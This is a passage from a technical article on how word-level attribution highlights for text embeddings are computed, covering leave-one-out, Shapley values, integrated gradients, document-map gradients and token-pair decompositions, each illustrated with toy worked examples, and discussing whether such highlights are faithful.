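# Word Highlights for Text Embeddings: How They Are Computed and How Reliable They Are

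## What a text embedding is and what a word highlight claims about it

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The numbers are the text's coordinates in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions, and the network is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A program can then search or group texts by measuring the distances between them, even when the texts share no words. However, a person cannot tell from the coordinates which words put a text where it is. Attribution methods try to show this by scoring each word's contribution to the result, and software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights on the words.

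### From words to a point

The encoder is the network that turns a text into its embedding. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "River" is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. For each token, the encoder looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers), which is the same wherever the token occurs, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention computes, for every token, a weighted sum over the vectors of the tokens around it and adds that sum to the token's own vector. The weights depend on the text, so "bank" comes out of the last layer with one vector in a text about rivers and a different one in a text about loans. Older systems such as Word2Vec and GloVe had no such layers and gave a word the same vector in every text. *Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark for spotting unusual texts, credits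 BERT, which Google released in 2018, with pioneering context-dependent vectors.

At this stage the text still has one vector per token, and pooling is the step that reduces them to one vector for the whole text. The standard choice, according to Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, is the plain average

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the last-layer vector of the $j$-th of $n$ tokens. The main alternative keeps the last token's vector and discards the rest. That sounds reckless, but many recent encoders grew out of language models that process text from left to right, and in those models only the last token can draw on the entire text. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) adds that training such a model to predict the next token encourages the final vector to encode everything before it. Both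 designs are in current use. In a comparison of encoders in *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026), Qwen-8B takes its 4,096 numbers from the last token, while EmbeddingGemma averages and then applies a further projection to reach 768.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $e$ and $f$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(e,f) = \frac{e\cdot f}{\|e\|\,\|f\|}.$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the value depend only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

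Embeddings are appealing largely because they make comparisons fast. Before Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, trained BERT to produce comparable embeddings, the accurate way to compare two sentences with it was to feed in both together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences then took 49,995,000 runs of the network, or about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time. With embeddings, the network runs once per sentence, which took about five seconds, and the cosine comparisons added a hundredth of a second. Search engines save time in the same way by storing the embeddings of a whole collection and computing a new one only for the query. The newest models also embed images in the same space as text. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes encoders that handle images of document pages but leave their predecessors' text embeddings unchanged,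 so operators can keep their existing indexes. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) introduces a lightweight model from Google that also accepts inputs other than text.

Embeddings are also used for clustering, which groups texts by closeness, and for maps that show each document as a dot. *The landscape of biomedical research* maps the abstracts of 21 million articles from the PubMed database. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, where clumps of dots correspond to topics such as video games or mathematics. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses some information, so *MedViz* (2026), a research assistant for biomedical literature, computes similarities in the full space and uses the two-dimensional coordinates only for display. Explaining why an article appears where it does on the map then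 involves different numbers from explaining why two articles are similar.

### What a highlight is for

A person can compare two photographs at a glance, but to compare two texts they have to read one and remember it while reading the other. The amount of reading grows quickly with a map or a list of search results. In *Visualizing Spatial Semantics of Dimensionally Reduced Text Embeddings*, Liu, North and Faust (2024) describe users of document maps who wonder "Why is this document positioned here" and can find out only by opening documents one by one. They remark that this somewhat defeats the purpose of having the map. If ten words out of three hundred account for a document's position, and a program can colour those ten, most of the reading becomes unnecessary.

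An attribution score is a number representing how much a token, or a pair of tokens from two texts, contributed to a chosen output of the model. A highlight shows this score as colour on a word. The chosen output, called the target, has to be a single number, but an embedding consists of hundreds of numbers, so somebody must decide what the target is. It might be the cosine similarity to another text, or the position along one direction, such as the left-to-right coordinate of a map. Nobody can check what a highlight claims unless its target is stated.

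### An average with exact parts

When an encoder looks up a fixed vector for each word and averages the vectors, the scores can be computed by simple division. In an invented example, such an encoder represents each word of the text "river bank flooded" with two numbers, the first for money and the second for water.

| Word | Fixed vector | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
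| bank | (6, 3) | (2, 1) |
| flooded | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| whole text | | (2, 4) |

Each share is the word's vector divided by three, and the shares add up exactly to the embedding. When the target is the water coordinate, "river" supplies 2 of the 4 units and gets the darkest colour. When the target is the money coordinate, "bank" supplies the whole value and the other two words stay white. The same text and encoder therefore produce two different highlights, and both are correct.

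Cosine similarity complicates matters a little. Suppose a second text, "heavy rain", has the embedding (0, 5). Its similarity to the first text is $4/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.89$, which splits in the same proportions as the water coordinate, with about 0.45 for "river" and 0.22 for each of the other words. If we delete "bank", the remaining two words average to (0, 4.5), which points in the same direction as "heavy rain", so the similarity rises to 1. "Bank" therefore has a positive share of the similarity, even though deleting it raises the similarity. These results are consistent because the share counts only the word's water coordinate, while deletion also removes its money coordinate, which had been turning the text's embedding away from that of "heavy rain". Even in this simple example, "contribution" has more than one meaning, and a highlighting method has to use one of them.

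Averages of fixed vectors were once a serious method and gave exact word shares, but their quality was considerably lower than that of Sentence-BERT. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosine similarities with human ratings on seven datasets. The rank correlation, multiplied by 100, was 61 for averaged GloVe vectors and about 75 for the smaller Sentence-BERT model.

### What context does to the arithmetic

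The better encoders lose this exactness because their layers let words change each other's vectors. Suppose the toy encoder gains a self-attention step, in which the presence of "river" moves the vector of "bank" from (6, 3) to (0, 6). The text now averages to (0, 5), and the position of "bank" supplies 2 units of water, as many as "river". The stored vector of "bank", (6, 3), would have supplied only 1 of those 2 units. The other exists only because the two words appear together, and the sums would be correct whether we credited it to "river", to "bank" or half to each. With last-token pooling, splitting the embedding by position becomes absurd, because the final token, quite possibly a full stop, would get all the colour.

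In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens. They calculated how strongly a small change to each input token would shift a given token's vector, and expressed each effect as a share of the total. After the first of BERT's twelve layers, the median share of a token in its own vector was 30.6 per cent. It fell to 14.4 per cent by the sixth layer and 10.7 per cent by the last, and in the last two layers some other token had the largest share in about 30 per cent of cases. The test sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would have given each less than 2 per cent, and a token's own share was still far larger than a typical neighbour's. Brunner and colleagues could also recover the original token from its last-layer vector 93 per cent of the time, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest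 match in the sentence. Reading the vectors word by word can therefore mislead, because the vector at "bank" is still recognisable as the one for "bank" even though most of what shaped it came from other tokens.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) seems to point the other way. It takes into account that a layer adds to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, and finds that context then makes up considerably less than half of the result. But this figure covers a single attention step, and small contributions from context accumulate over layers. If every layer preserved 80 per cent of a token's own content and these shares simply multiplied, about 7 per cent would remain after twelve layers. That is a rough calculation, and none of these percentages should be taken as exact. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*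 (2023) notes that there is no gold standard for what happens inside a model against which to check its own method or its rivals.

The BERT model that Brunner and colleagues studied had no special training for embeddings. Such training probably makes word-by-word reading harder. It typically pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart, and it acts on the pooled average, not directly on individual token vectors. Hara and colleagues compared BERT with GTE-base, an encoder derived from BERT through this kind of training, and found that GTE-base's token vectors cluster much more tightly around each text's average, especially in the later layers. This helps search, because averaging vectors that are nearly alike loses little, but it also means that splitting the embedding by position would give every word almost the same colour.

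Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that last-layer vectors are "technically no longer bound to the input tokens" and that matching them across two texts can be misleading. Attribution methods can avoid this problem by tracing the target back through the layers to the stored input vectors, each of which still belongs to one token. They still need a rule for dividing the shared unit of water.

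### Faithful and plausible highlights

Different rules give different colours, so we need a standard for judging highlights. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice often means how closely it matches the words they would have marked themselves.

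A highlight can be plausible but unfaithful, as an invented example shows. Two letters reach a city council, one asking for a cycle lane on Mill Road and one objecting to it. An encoder gives them a similarity of 0.84, and a program highlights "cycle lane" and "Mill Road" in both, which looks reasonable to a reader. Suppose, however, that both letters carry the letterhead of the same residents' association. Removing the letterhead lowers the similarity to 0.40, whereas replacing the cycle lane with a bus stop in one letter barely changes the score. The highlight is unfaithful because the score depends far more on the letterhead than on the cycle lane. A council officer who trusts the highlight will expect a search to find the other letters about cycle lanes, including those on plain paper, and will miss them.

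Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation. They also argue that asking people whether a highlight looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people would need to know how the model works to judge that, and then they would not need the highlight. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking output and would do better at their task, although every highlight misrepresents how the model works.

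Some people who build highlights do not aim for faithfulness. Gleicher, Leppenan and Bai (2024), in *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design*, present a system that colours words in scientific abstracts to suggest why a document sits in its region of a map or resembles another. They state that these explanations may not describe the cause of the system's decisions and offer instead "a plausible and interpretable reconstruction". That may be enough for a researcher looking for related papers, since a coloured word can lead to a better search term even if it does not reflect what the encoder did. It would not help someone trying to discover the letterhead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether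 or not it is faithful or the model is correct.

A highlight probably can't be perfectly faithful, because it reduces a long computation to one number per word. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a highlight as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, but "river" and "bank" do not. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

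## Scoring single words for their effect on a text's position

Each output of a classifier has a known meaning, such as the probability that a review is positive, so it is easy to choose which output a highlight should explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that the coordinates of an embedding have no such labels, so a highlight that explained a single coordinate would not be useful. A developer therefore writes a function $g$ that turns the whole embedding into one meaningful number, and the method scores the words for their effect on $g$.

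### Four ways to turn a position into a number

The simplest target is the distance that the embedding moves when a word disappears. Write $e(x)$ for the embedding of a text $x$, and $x_{\setminus j}$ for the same text without its $j$-th token. The distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity:

$$d_j = 1-\cos\big(e(x),\,e(x_{\setminus j})\big).$$

This number is never negative. It measures how much a word affects the text's position, but not whether the word brings the text closer to anything in particular.

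Someone looking at a search result wants to know specifically why this document resembles the query. The natural target is then the similarity to a fixed text $r$, here the query, given by $g(x)=\cos(e(x),e(r))$.

A third target is the position along a direction, $g(x)=\hat e(x)\cdot u$, where $\hat e(x)$ is the embedding scaled to length one and $u$ is a vector that the developer chooses. It may point to the centre of a cluster, or from one cluster to another. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, build $u$ from two sets of examples, a corpus $C$ that interests the user and a foil $F$ to contrast it with. Their target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

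$$g(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(e(x),e(c)\big)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\cos\big(e(x),e(f)\big)=\hat e(x)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\hat e(c)-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\hat e(f)\Big).$$

The second form follows because every cosine here is a dot product with $\hat e(x)$, which factors out of both sums. Suppose a city council wants to know why a letter lies close to the letters about cycle lanes. The words "Dear Councillor" make it more similar to those letters, but also to every other letter in the council's files. Subtracting the foil largely cancels this effect. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on images, but the formula works for any encoder.

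The fourth target is a text's position on a document map. A dimension-reduction algorithm $P$ turns the embedding into two coordinates, $(v_1,v_2)=P(e(x))$, and each coordinate is a separate target. $P$ usually also depends on all the other documents on the map.

The table shows how much the choice of target matters. It gives the effect on three targets of deleting each word from "river bank flooded", using the toy encoder from the previous section, which averages fixed word vectors.

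| Deleted word | Distance moved | Fall in similarity to "heavy rain" | Fall in the money coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.05 | 0.19 | −1 |
| bank | 0.11 | −0.11 | 2 |
| flooded | 0.01 | 0.06 | −1 |

"Bank" has the largest effect on the text's position, but "river" contributes most to its similarity to "heavy rain". "River" scores −1 in the last column, even though it has nothing to do with money in this encoder, because the encoder takes an average. Deleting "river" raises the weight of "bank" from a third to a half, which increases the money coordinate. Deleting any word from an averaged embedding raises the weight of the remaining words, so a word with no relevant content can still receive a highlight colour.

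### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out is the method behind the table. A program embeds the full text, deletes one token, embeds what remains and records the change in the target:

$$s_j=g(x)-g(x_{\setminus j}).$$

The method then restores the token and moves on to the next. A text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ runs of the encoder, or 301 for an abstract of 300 tokens. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial encoders that return only the final embedding.

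*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) applied leave-one-out to sentence vectors early on, under the name "omission score". The model read image captions word by word, and one part of it had learned to predict the picture from the caption. In one caption, "pizza" had the highest score. With the full caption, the model retrieved a photograph of a pizza on a plate, and without "pizza" it retrieved a table with salad-like dishes. In another caption, deleting "baby" changed the result from a baby on a bed with a laptop to a grown man lying on a bed.

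The study also found that leave-one-out scores depend on context as well as on the word itself. Word identity alone explained 48 per cent of the variation in scores for the picture-predicting part of the network and 38 per cent for a second part that predicted the next word. Adding the word's grammatical role and position made the scores easier to predict. The same nouns scored high as the subject of a sentence and low after "and", as "baby" does in "a cow and its baby eating grass". In a version of the network that only added up fixed word vectors, the extra information helped only slightly, as we would expect.

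A low score needs more careful interpretation. Cosine similarity registers small but important changes poorly in long passages, a well-known weakness that *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes. The paper changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a 44-word sentence about research grants, and the cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.96. A low score for "not" in a long sentence therefore shows that the encoder barely reacts to the word, though a reader may need it to understand the sentence. *How do Words Contribute to Sentence Semantics?* (Yao, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses a perturbation method to test whether sentence encoders concentrate on the main content, judging them against datasets of shortened sentences. On three datasets, a model for recognising how texts relate to each other captured the essential content better than several sentence encoders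 trained without labelled data.

### When one word changes the effect of another

Leave-one-out works poorly when words interact. In an invented example, the target is a text's position along a direction from hostile to enthusiastic reviews. Its value is 0 for the empty text, 0 for "not", 1 for "good" and −0.6 for "not good".

Deleting "good" leaves "not", so the score of "good" is $-0.6-0=-0.6$. Deleting "not" leaves "good", so the score of "not" is $-0.6-1=-1.6$. The two scores add up to $-2.2$, but the target is $-0.6$, because leave-one-out counts the interaction between the words twice. The interaction is the part of the target that neither word produces alone, $-0.6-0-1+0=-1.6$, and removing either word removes all of it.

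Shapley values count an effect shared by several words only once. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a text, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the target when that word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
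| "not", then "good" | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.6 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Average | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

In every order the changes add up to the full difference between the empty text and the complete one, so the averages do too. This is the completeness property. For $n$ tokens, with $v(S)$ standing for the target when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, the general formula is

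$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all tokens, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ arrive before token $j$.

The two methods disagree on whether "good" makes the text more hostile or more enthusiastic, but both results are correct. One method measures the effect of adding "good" once "not" is there, a drop of 0.6 in the target. The other averages the effect of adding "good" over both orders, a rise of 0.2. A reader who sees the word in red or green cannot tell which effect the colour represents.

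The Shapley answer has a mathematical justification, though it rests on assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review the proof that Shapley values are the only scores to meet four conditions. The scores must be complete, interchangeable words must get equal scores, a word that never changes the target must get zero, and when two targets are added, their scores must add too. The proof splits the target into a sum of simpler ones. In the example, the first equals 1 whenever "good" is present, and the second equals −1.6 when both words are. In the first, "not" changes nothing and gets 0, so "good" gets 1. In the second, the words are interchangeable and get −0.8 each. Adding these gives +0.2 for "good" and −0.8 for "not". The same argument covers texts of any length, because every possible set of target values can be written as such a sum. But the interaction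 is split evenly only because the second condition requires equal scores for interchangeable words. Someone who thinks that "not" acts on "good", but not the reverse, has no reason to accept that condition.

The main practical obstacle is the number of runs required. An exact calculation evaluates the target on all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ tokens, which takes 1,048,576 runs for 20 tokens, and Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible for longer texts. Averaging over a random sample of token orders can reduce the number of runs. Each order takes about $n$ runs, and the average is complete because the result for each order is complete. However, the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the scores by weighted regression.

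Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, reduce the number of runs by scoring each word only in combination with nearby words. Their example is a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" is neither positive nor negative on its own, so its score has to come from its combinations with other words, and the words that matter are close by. L-Shapley considers only the subsets of tokens within $k$ places of the word and takes $2^{2k}n$ runs for a text of $n$ tokens. With $k=2$, that is 4,800 runs for 300 tokens. C-Shapley keeps only unbroken phrases, which avoids fragments such as "It not heartwarming" and reduces the number of runs to the order of $k^2n$. Both methods can miss interactions between distant words, and their scores do not in general add up to the target. Chen and colleagues prove that the approximation is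 good when a word is nearly independent of the distant text once the nearby words are known.

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured how far the joint effect of two tokens departs from the sum of their separate effects, in BERT and in the language model GPT-2. This interaction weakened steadily with the distance between the tokens, and in BERT it was stronger inside fixed expressions such as "break a leg" than between average pairs. These results are some evidence for the local shortcut, although the models were predicting missing or following words, and an encoder trained to embed whole texts may behave differently. Singhvi and colleagues also show that the target can be chosen last. They compute an effect for every coordinate of the output vector and only then reduce the results to one number by taking the length of the resulting vector. This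 number doesn't show the sign of the effect, since a length is never negative.

### Using slopes instead of deletions

Gradient methods do not delete anything. They look at how quickly the target would change if the numbers in a token's stored vector changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and a network can compute it for all tokens at once by working backwards from the target, in what is called a backward pass. With $w_j$ for the stored vector of token $j$, gradient times input is

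$$s_j=w_j\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_j}.$$

The score estimates how much the target would fall if the vector shrank to zero while the slope stayed constant. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text.

The slope rarely stays the same, so the scores are not complete. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the simple example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope and the score are both zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

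Gradient times input can't explain a text's position if the target is the text's cosine similarity to its own original embedding. That similarity is already at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so every word scores zero and none is highlighted. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead use the plain dot product with the original embedding, which has no maximum there. They prove that for any complete method whose scores add when targets are added, the word scores sum to the squared length of the embedding minus a constant.

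Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, solve the problem of flat regions. The program chooses a reference input $w'$, such as a row of padding tokens (meaningless fillers), and moves in a straight line from it to the real input, adding up the slopes along the way:

$$s_j=(w_j-w'_j)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_j}\big(w'+\alpha(w-w')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

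In the flat example the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2\times 0.5=1$, as it should be. The scores are complete because, at each point of the path, the terms for all tokens sum to the rate at which the target changes along it, and integrating that rate gives $g(w)-g(w')$. In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to approximately $g(w)-g(w')$, and to use more steps if they do not.

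That check is worth making with cosine similarity. Their suggested reference for text is a row of all-zero vectors, because they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. But in the toy encoder, an all-zero input has the embedding (0, 0), which has no direction, so its cosine similarity to any text is undefined. Along the path from there to "river bank flooded", the angle never changes, and the slopes grow without limit near the start. The score of "river" for similarity to "heavy rain" would be 0.32 with 20 steps and 0.56 with 300, while the three words' scores would always sum to zero. Real encoders add constants, such as vectors for word position, so their all-zero input rarely has a zero embedding and the failure is unlikely to be this complete. A reference with a clearly nonzero embedding avoids the problem.

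Integrated gradients also depend on inputs that no text produces, such as a vector halfway between padding and "not". In the "not good" example, let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" go from absent to present. The formulas $b-1.6ab$ and $b-1.6a^2b$ give the same targets for all four possible texts. Integrated gradients match the Shapley values for the first formula, −0.8 for "not" and +0.2 for "good", but give −1.07 and +0.47 for the second. So two encoders could produce the same embedding for every real text and still get different highlights.

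Even when the function is fully known, the two complete methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, with zero as the reference for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because it determines the result along the entire path, whereas Shapley values give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective". The choice of reference matters just as much. If we compare "not good" with "good" preceded by padding, instead of with an empty text, only "not" changes, so it receives the whole difference of −1.6 and "good" gets 0. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the product of two inputs. They conclude that a highlight is meaningful only relative to such choices, and that anyone who publishes one should report them.

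| Method | Cost for $n$ tokens | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n+1$ runs | no |
| Gradient times input | one run and one backward pass | no |
| Integrated gradients | often 20 to 300 runs, each with a backward pass | yes, if there are enough steps and the target is well-behaved along the path |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ runs | yes |
| Shapley values from $M$ random orders | about $Mn$ runs | yes |

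The table does not rank the methods by faithfulness, which takes experiments to measure. A reader of two similar texts would also want to know which word in one goes with which word in the other. All of the methods can leave this out, and showing it requires scores for pairs of words.

### Words on a document map

For document maps, a gradient has further to travel, because a layout algorithm sits between the embedding and the dot on the screen. Liu and colleagues carry it the whole way back. Their system embeds each document with BERT and places it on the map with one of two standard algorithms. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to preserve the distances between documents, while t-SNE mainly tries to keep close neighbours together. Liu and colleagues adapted both to run in the same software as the encoder, so that a backward pass can go from a map coordinate through the layout and the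 encoder to the words. One pass per coordinate gives two rates of change for each word, which the system combines into a magnitude:

$$m_j=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\partial v_1}{\partial w_j}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\partial v_2}{\partial w_j}\Big)^2}.$$

The formula treats a word as a single variable, but a word enters the encoder as several hundred numbers. Each number has its own rate, so a program also needs a rule for combining these rates into one.

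The two rates together form an arrow that shows which way a word would move the document. Liu and colleagues tried using the arrows but found the directions inconsistent from case to case, and kept only their lengths. One advantage of using lengths is that rotating the map doesn't change them, though it changes both coordinates of an arrow. This is useful because "left" and "up" have no fixed meaning in either algorithm's maps. But dropping the directions loses considerable information, because a user can see that "smoking" affects a document's position but not whether it moves the document towards its neighbours or away from them.

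The system displays the magnitudes as a heat map on the text of a selected document and as word clouds over the map of documents. To draw the clouds, it takes the twenty words with the largest magnitudes in each document and groups documents that share one of these words. It prints each word at the centre of its group, giving more weight to documents that use the word often. The word's size reflects the combined magnitudes. Each word appears only once, so a word that matters in two distant clusters may end up in the empty space between them. Liu and colleagues suggest splitting such groups by location.

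They demonstrate the system on research articles about COVID-19 and four risk factors. With an ordinary BERT model, the articles did not separate by risk factor, and the prominent words formed no pattern. In one article the strongest words were "religion" and "COVID". After the model was trained further to separate the four categories, the articles formed four clusters on the map, with "smoking", "neurological", "kidney" and "cancer" among the prominent words. The system now highlighted "smoking" and "smoke" in the same article. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the highlights are plausible, since anyone would expect these words from a model trained on these categories.

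In a second demonstration, on BBC news articles about sport and technology, the word clouds for both algorithms featured "tennis", but MDS gave more prominence to words such as "champion" and "slovakia". When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradients with BERT's attention weights, the prominent words were identical for both maps. BERT computes these weights before the layout algorithm runs, so they cannot fully explain a text's position on the map. The gradients do take the layout algorithm into account, but this does not guarantee that they are accurate.

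An earlier system removed every occurrence of a word, embedded the document again and fitted it into the finished map. Liu and colleagues object that this changes the document's meaning, merges occurrences that may play different roles, and may put the altered document somewhere a fresh layout would not. Their own method needs two backward passes per document, each taking about one second, and tracking the gradients slows the initial computation by about 12 per cent. This is fast for a few thousand documents, but for a map of 21 million abstracts, like the one of PubMed, the backward passes alone would take about 16 months if run one after another. Like all methods that use plain gradients, it measures how a document would move if a word changed slightly, which may differ a good deal from what the word contributed to the document's position.

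### What small changes to tokens do

Replacing a word is an alternative when deleting it would make the text unnatural. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens with the token whose stored vector was most similar and measured how far the model's vectors moved. They used 500 film reviews and a BERT model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The tokens whose replacement had the smallest effect were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. Three distance measures agreed on which tokens these were, with correlations of 0.99. Rare words produced larger shifts than common ones.

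Conti and colleagues measured these shifts at the input, before the first layer, so their result doesn't establish that rare words matter most to a text's embedding. At that stage the tokens have not yet influenced each other, so the shift essentially reflects the distance between the old token's stored vector and the new one's. The result mostly shows that rare words lack close substitutes, which is part of the explanation Conti and colleagues offer. They followed only the smallest changes, five per review, through the layers. On average the difference grew with depth until the last layer, where it shrank, perhaps because that layer had adapted to classifying reviews. They caution that they studied one model, one task and one kind of replacement.

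Ghasvarianjahromi, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure*, put leave-one-out scores to practical use. They consider a search query that loses some of its tokens on the way to the search engine, for instance because a network drops packets of data. Sending important tokens several times protects them. To decide which tokens are important, they compute the distance $d_j$ for each one, and then choose the numbers of copies $r_j$ that maximise

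$$\sum_j\big(1-\epsilon^{\,r_j}\big)\,d_j$$

for a fixed total number of copies, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of losing any single copy. Suppose half of all copies get lost, and a query has two tokens with scores of 0.30 and 0.05. Sending each once preserves an expected 0.175. Sending the first twice and the second not at all preserves 0.225, so the scheme drops the second token.

Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues tested this with the encoder e5-large-v2 on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and had a language model write 29 further questions for each answer. A search counted as correct if it found the document that the undamaged query would have found. Repeating tokens according to their scores led to fewer errors than sending every token once, whether the right document had to rank first, in the top three or in the top five. The advantage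 persisted under compression. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking highlight, because the scores predicted which tokens' loss would hurt the search most. However, adding up leave-one-out scores ignores interactions between words, like the one in "not good". The researchers also compared their scheme only with sending each token once, so a simpler rule, such as repeating the rarest words, might have done as well.

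## Scoring pairs of words across two texts

Suppose a search for "flood insurance" finds a page headed "storm cover". A single-word highlight can colour "cover", but it can't show whether the encoder matched it with "insurance" or with "flood". To show that, a method has to score every pair of words across the two texts. The result is a token-pair matrix, with a row for each token of the first text and a column for each token of the second.

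### Why a similarity splits into pairs

A dot product multiplies the two embeddings together, so if each is a sum of word shares, multiplying out the brackets produces one term for every pair of words. With $u_i$ for the share of the $i$-th word of text $a$, and $v_j$ for the share of the $j$-th word of text $b$,

$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)=\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot v_j.$$

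The toy encoder from the earlier sections averages fixed word vectors, with one coordinate for money and one for water. Suppose it stores (0, 6) for "flood" and "storm" and (6, 0) for "insurance" and "cover". Both texts then have the embedding (3, 3), and the pair scores are as follows.

| | storm | cover | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| flood | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| insurance | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The four scores add up to the dot product, 18. Both embeddings have length $\sqrt{18}$, so dividing each score by 18 gives an exact decomposition of the cosine similarity, which is 1. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from this linear case and then look for a similar decomposition for deep networks.

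A cruder encoder might store (3, 3) for all four words. The embeddings, the similarity and the row totals would be the same as before, and only the individual cells would show the difference. Every cell would hold 4.5, so "flood" would match "cover" as well as it matches "storm".

A modern encoder's layers mix the words, so such shares can't be read from it directly. The main attribution methods for pairs estimate the shares differently, but they all multiply them in the same way.

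### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients from one text to two. "Siamese" means that one network embeds both texts separately. Integrated gradients start from the difference between the target's values at the real input and at a reference input. With two texts there are two references, so the method starts from a difference between differences. Let $a$ and $b$ be the input vectors of the two texts, $r_a$ and $r_b$ rows of padding tokens of the same lengths, and $f(a,b)=e(a)\cdot e(b)$. Then

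$$D=\big[f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)\big]-\big[f(a,r_b)-f(r_a,r_b)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the similarity to $b$ rises when text $a$ replaces padding, and the second is how much the similarity to padding rises with the same replacement. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part of the similarity that depends on both texts.

A difference between two endpoints equals the integral of the slope between them. Using this fact once for each text gives a double integral:

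$$D=\sum_{p,q}\int_{r_b}^{b}\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_p\,\partial y_q}\,dx_p\,dy_q,$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over all the numbers in the two inputs. The second derivative measures how the slope for one number in the first text changes as a number in the second text changes. Because $f$ is a dot product, this derivative is a sum of products:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_p\,\partial y_q}=\sum_k\frac{\partial e_k(x)}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial e_k(y)}{\partial y_q}.$$

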